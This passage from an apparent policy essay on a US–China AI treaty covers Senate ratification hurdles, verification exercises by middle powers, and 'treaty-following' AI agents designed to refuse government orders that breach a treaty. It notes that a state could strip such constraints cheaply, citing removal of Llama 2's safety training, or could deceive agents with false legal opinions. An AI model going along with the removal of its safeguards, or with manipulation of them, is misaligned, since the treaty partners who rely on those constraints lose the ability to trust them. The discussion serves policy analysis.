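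Cheating by the leadership would be even harder to stop from within, because engineers could not safely expose it. But the Soviet Union, despite its secrecy, signed and kept some useful agreements, especially those that American satellites could check. A treaty with China should therefore rely as little as possible on Chinese institutions to expose violations.

### Obstacles in the United States

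The United States would have more trouble joining a treaty. Ratification would need 67 votes if all 100 senators voted. The nuclear test ban received only 48 in 1999. The New START treaty on nuclear weapons passed by 71 to 26 in 2010, after President Obama promised to spend heavily on modernising the American arsenal. An AI treaty might need a similar bargain, such as more money for military AI that the treaty does not restrict.

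The Republicans lost control of Congress in the November 2026 elections, but the Democrats would still need Republican votes to reach the 67 required for the Senate to approve a treaty. Trump would also have to support the treaty, since the Senate can't ratify one that the president refuses to join. His opposition to global regulation is therefore a more immediate obstacle than the Senate.

A president can avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement, but the next president can abandon it. The United States joined the nuclear deal with Iran without Senate approval in 2015 and left in 2018. Chinese leaders would have good reason to expect the same of an AI agreement. Even ratification would not fully reassure them, because American presidents have also withdrawn from ratified treaties without asking the Senate.

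Congress could also weaken the treaty in the laws that put it into effect. In 1998, a year after the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed a law that lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. The law also forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad. Nearly every frontier model now has some military value. A similar exception for AI could therefore remove the most important data centres from inspection, and China would almost certainly demand the same exception.

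### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes making promises harder to abandon by using AI agents that obey their government unless an order would breach a treaty. Before acting, such an agent would check its plan against the treaty's text, any interpretations the parties had agreed on and the facts it knew. It would refuse to commit a clear breach and could ask a lawyer about a doubtful case.

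Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and an official orders two runs of 8 × 10²³ on the same model at different sites. Each is below the limit, but together they reach 1.6 × 10²⁴. A program that only checked the size of each job would approve both, while a good treaty-following agent would notice that they were parts of one project and refuse. To do this, the agent would have to consider the limit's purpose as well as its wording, as international law requires of anyone who interprets a treaty.

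This could make cheating harder for a government that used such agents throughout its ministries and laboratories. The government would have to assign people to the forbidden work or build agents without the constraint, and more people would know the secret. If that raised the chance of detection from 25% to 40%, compliance would become the better choice in the original example.

But the government would still control the agents. In 2023 Lermen and colleagues removed most of the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 model for less than $200. A state with its own engineers and full access to a model could probably remove a treaty constraint in the same way.

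A government might find it easier to reinterpret a treaty than to change the model. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced that the 1972 treaty on missile defences allowed far more testing of new technologies than the Senate had understood when it approved it. A government could give its AI agents a similar legal opinion, or falsely tell them that the other side had already withdrawn. An agent in a sealed military network would have little means of checking.

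The two governments could make this harder by requiring joint approval for any change to the agents or their legal instructions, and letting inspectors confirm which version was running. The constraint would then depend on inspections, as other treaty limits do.

### What middle powers can do without the two leaders

Other countries can develop methods of verifying compliance that the United States and China may later want. In 1976 a Swedish initiative led to a group of experts in Geneva to work on detecting nuclear explosions from ground tremors. Its members spent two decades testing a monitoring network, and the 1996 test ban drew heavily on their work. From 2007 Britain and Norway practised inspecting the destruction of nuclear warheads, and in one exercise Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played the nuclear power.

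Countries such as Canada, Japan and Singapore could run similar exercises with a small data centre. One team would hide a forbidden training run among ordinary jobs while another tried to find it. The results would show how often inspectors missed a real violation or reported a false one. A government would need both error rates, among other things, to judge whether a treaty would deter cheating.

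A joint ban on frontier AI would achieve less if the countries that build it stayed out. More than 160 states have joined the 1997 treaty against landmines, but the United States, China and Russia never did. The treaty probably made mines less acceptable even to some outsiders, though the United States still supplied them to Ukraine in 2024. Finland left the treaty in January 2026 because it feared Russia, which shows how quickly a threat can change a government's view of arms control. Eight months later, Finland and Norway launched an appeal for control of frontier AI.

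Middle powers could use their purchases more effectively by agreeing to buy AI only from companies that promise to report, within 72 hours, any break-in at a public body in any of their countries. This would need no new treaty and no approval from Washington or Beijing. It would bind only companies that want government contracts, but many AI companies do.

Withholding important supplies would be much riskier. The Dutch company ASML could slow the whole industry by refusing to sell its chipmaking machines, but it makes the light source for the most advanced ones in San Diego, where the American government could retaliate. The Netherlands also relies on American forces for its defence. South Korea and Japan, which make essential memory chips and chipmaking equipment, have the same problem.

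Smaller countries can also host discussions that the United States and China would rather not hold officially. Sheehan recommends unofficial dialogues for less sensitive subjects, and engineers from American and Chinese companies might speak more freely there than diplomats can. Participants could agree on what counts as a serious AI incident, what to report and how soon. Middle powers could try these rules among themselves first and learn which reports were useful and which were false alarms. If an accident then made the American and Chinese governments want a working channel for reporting incidents quickly, they could copy the middle powers' system.
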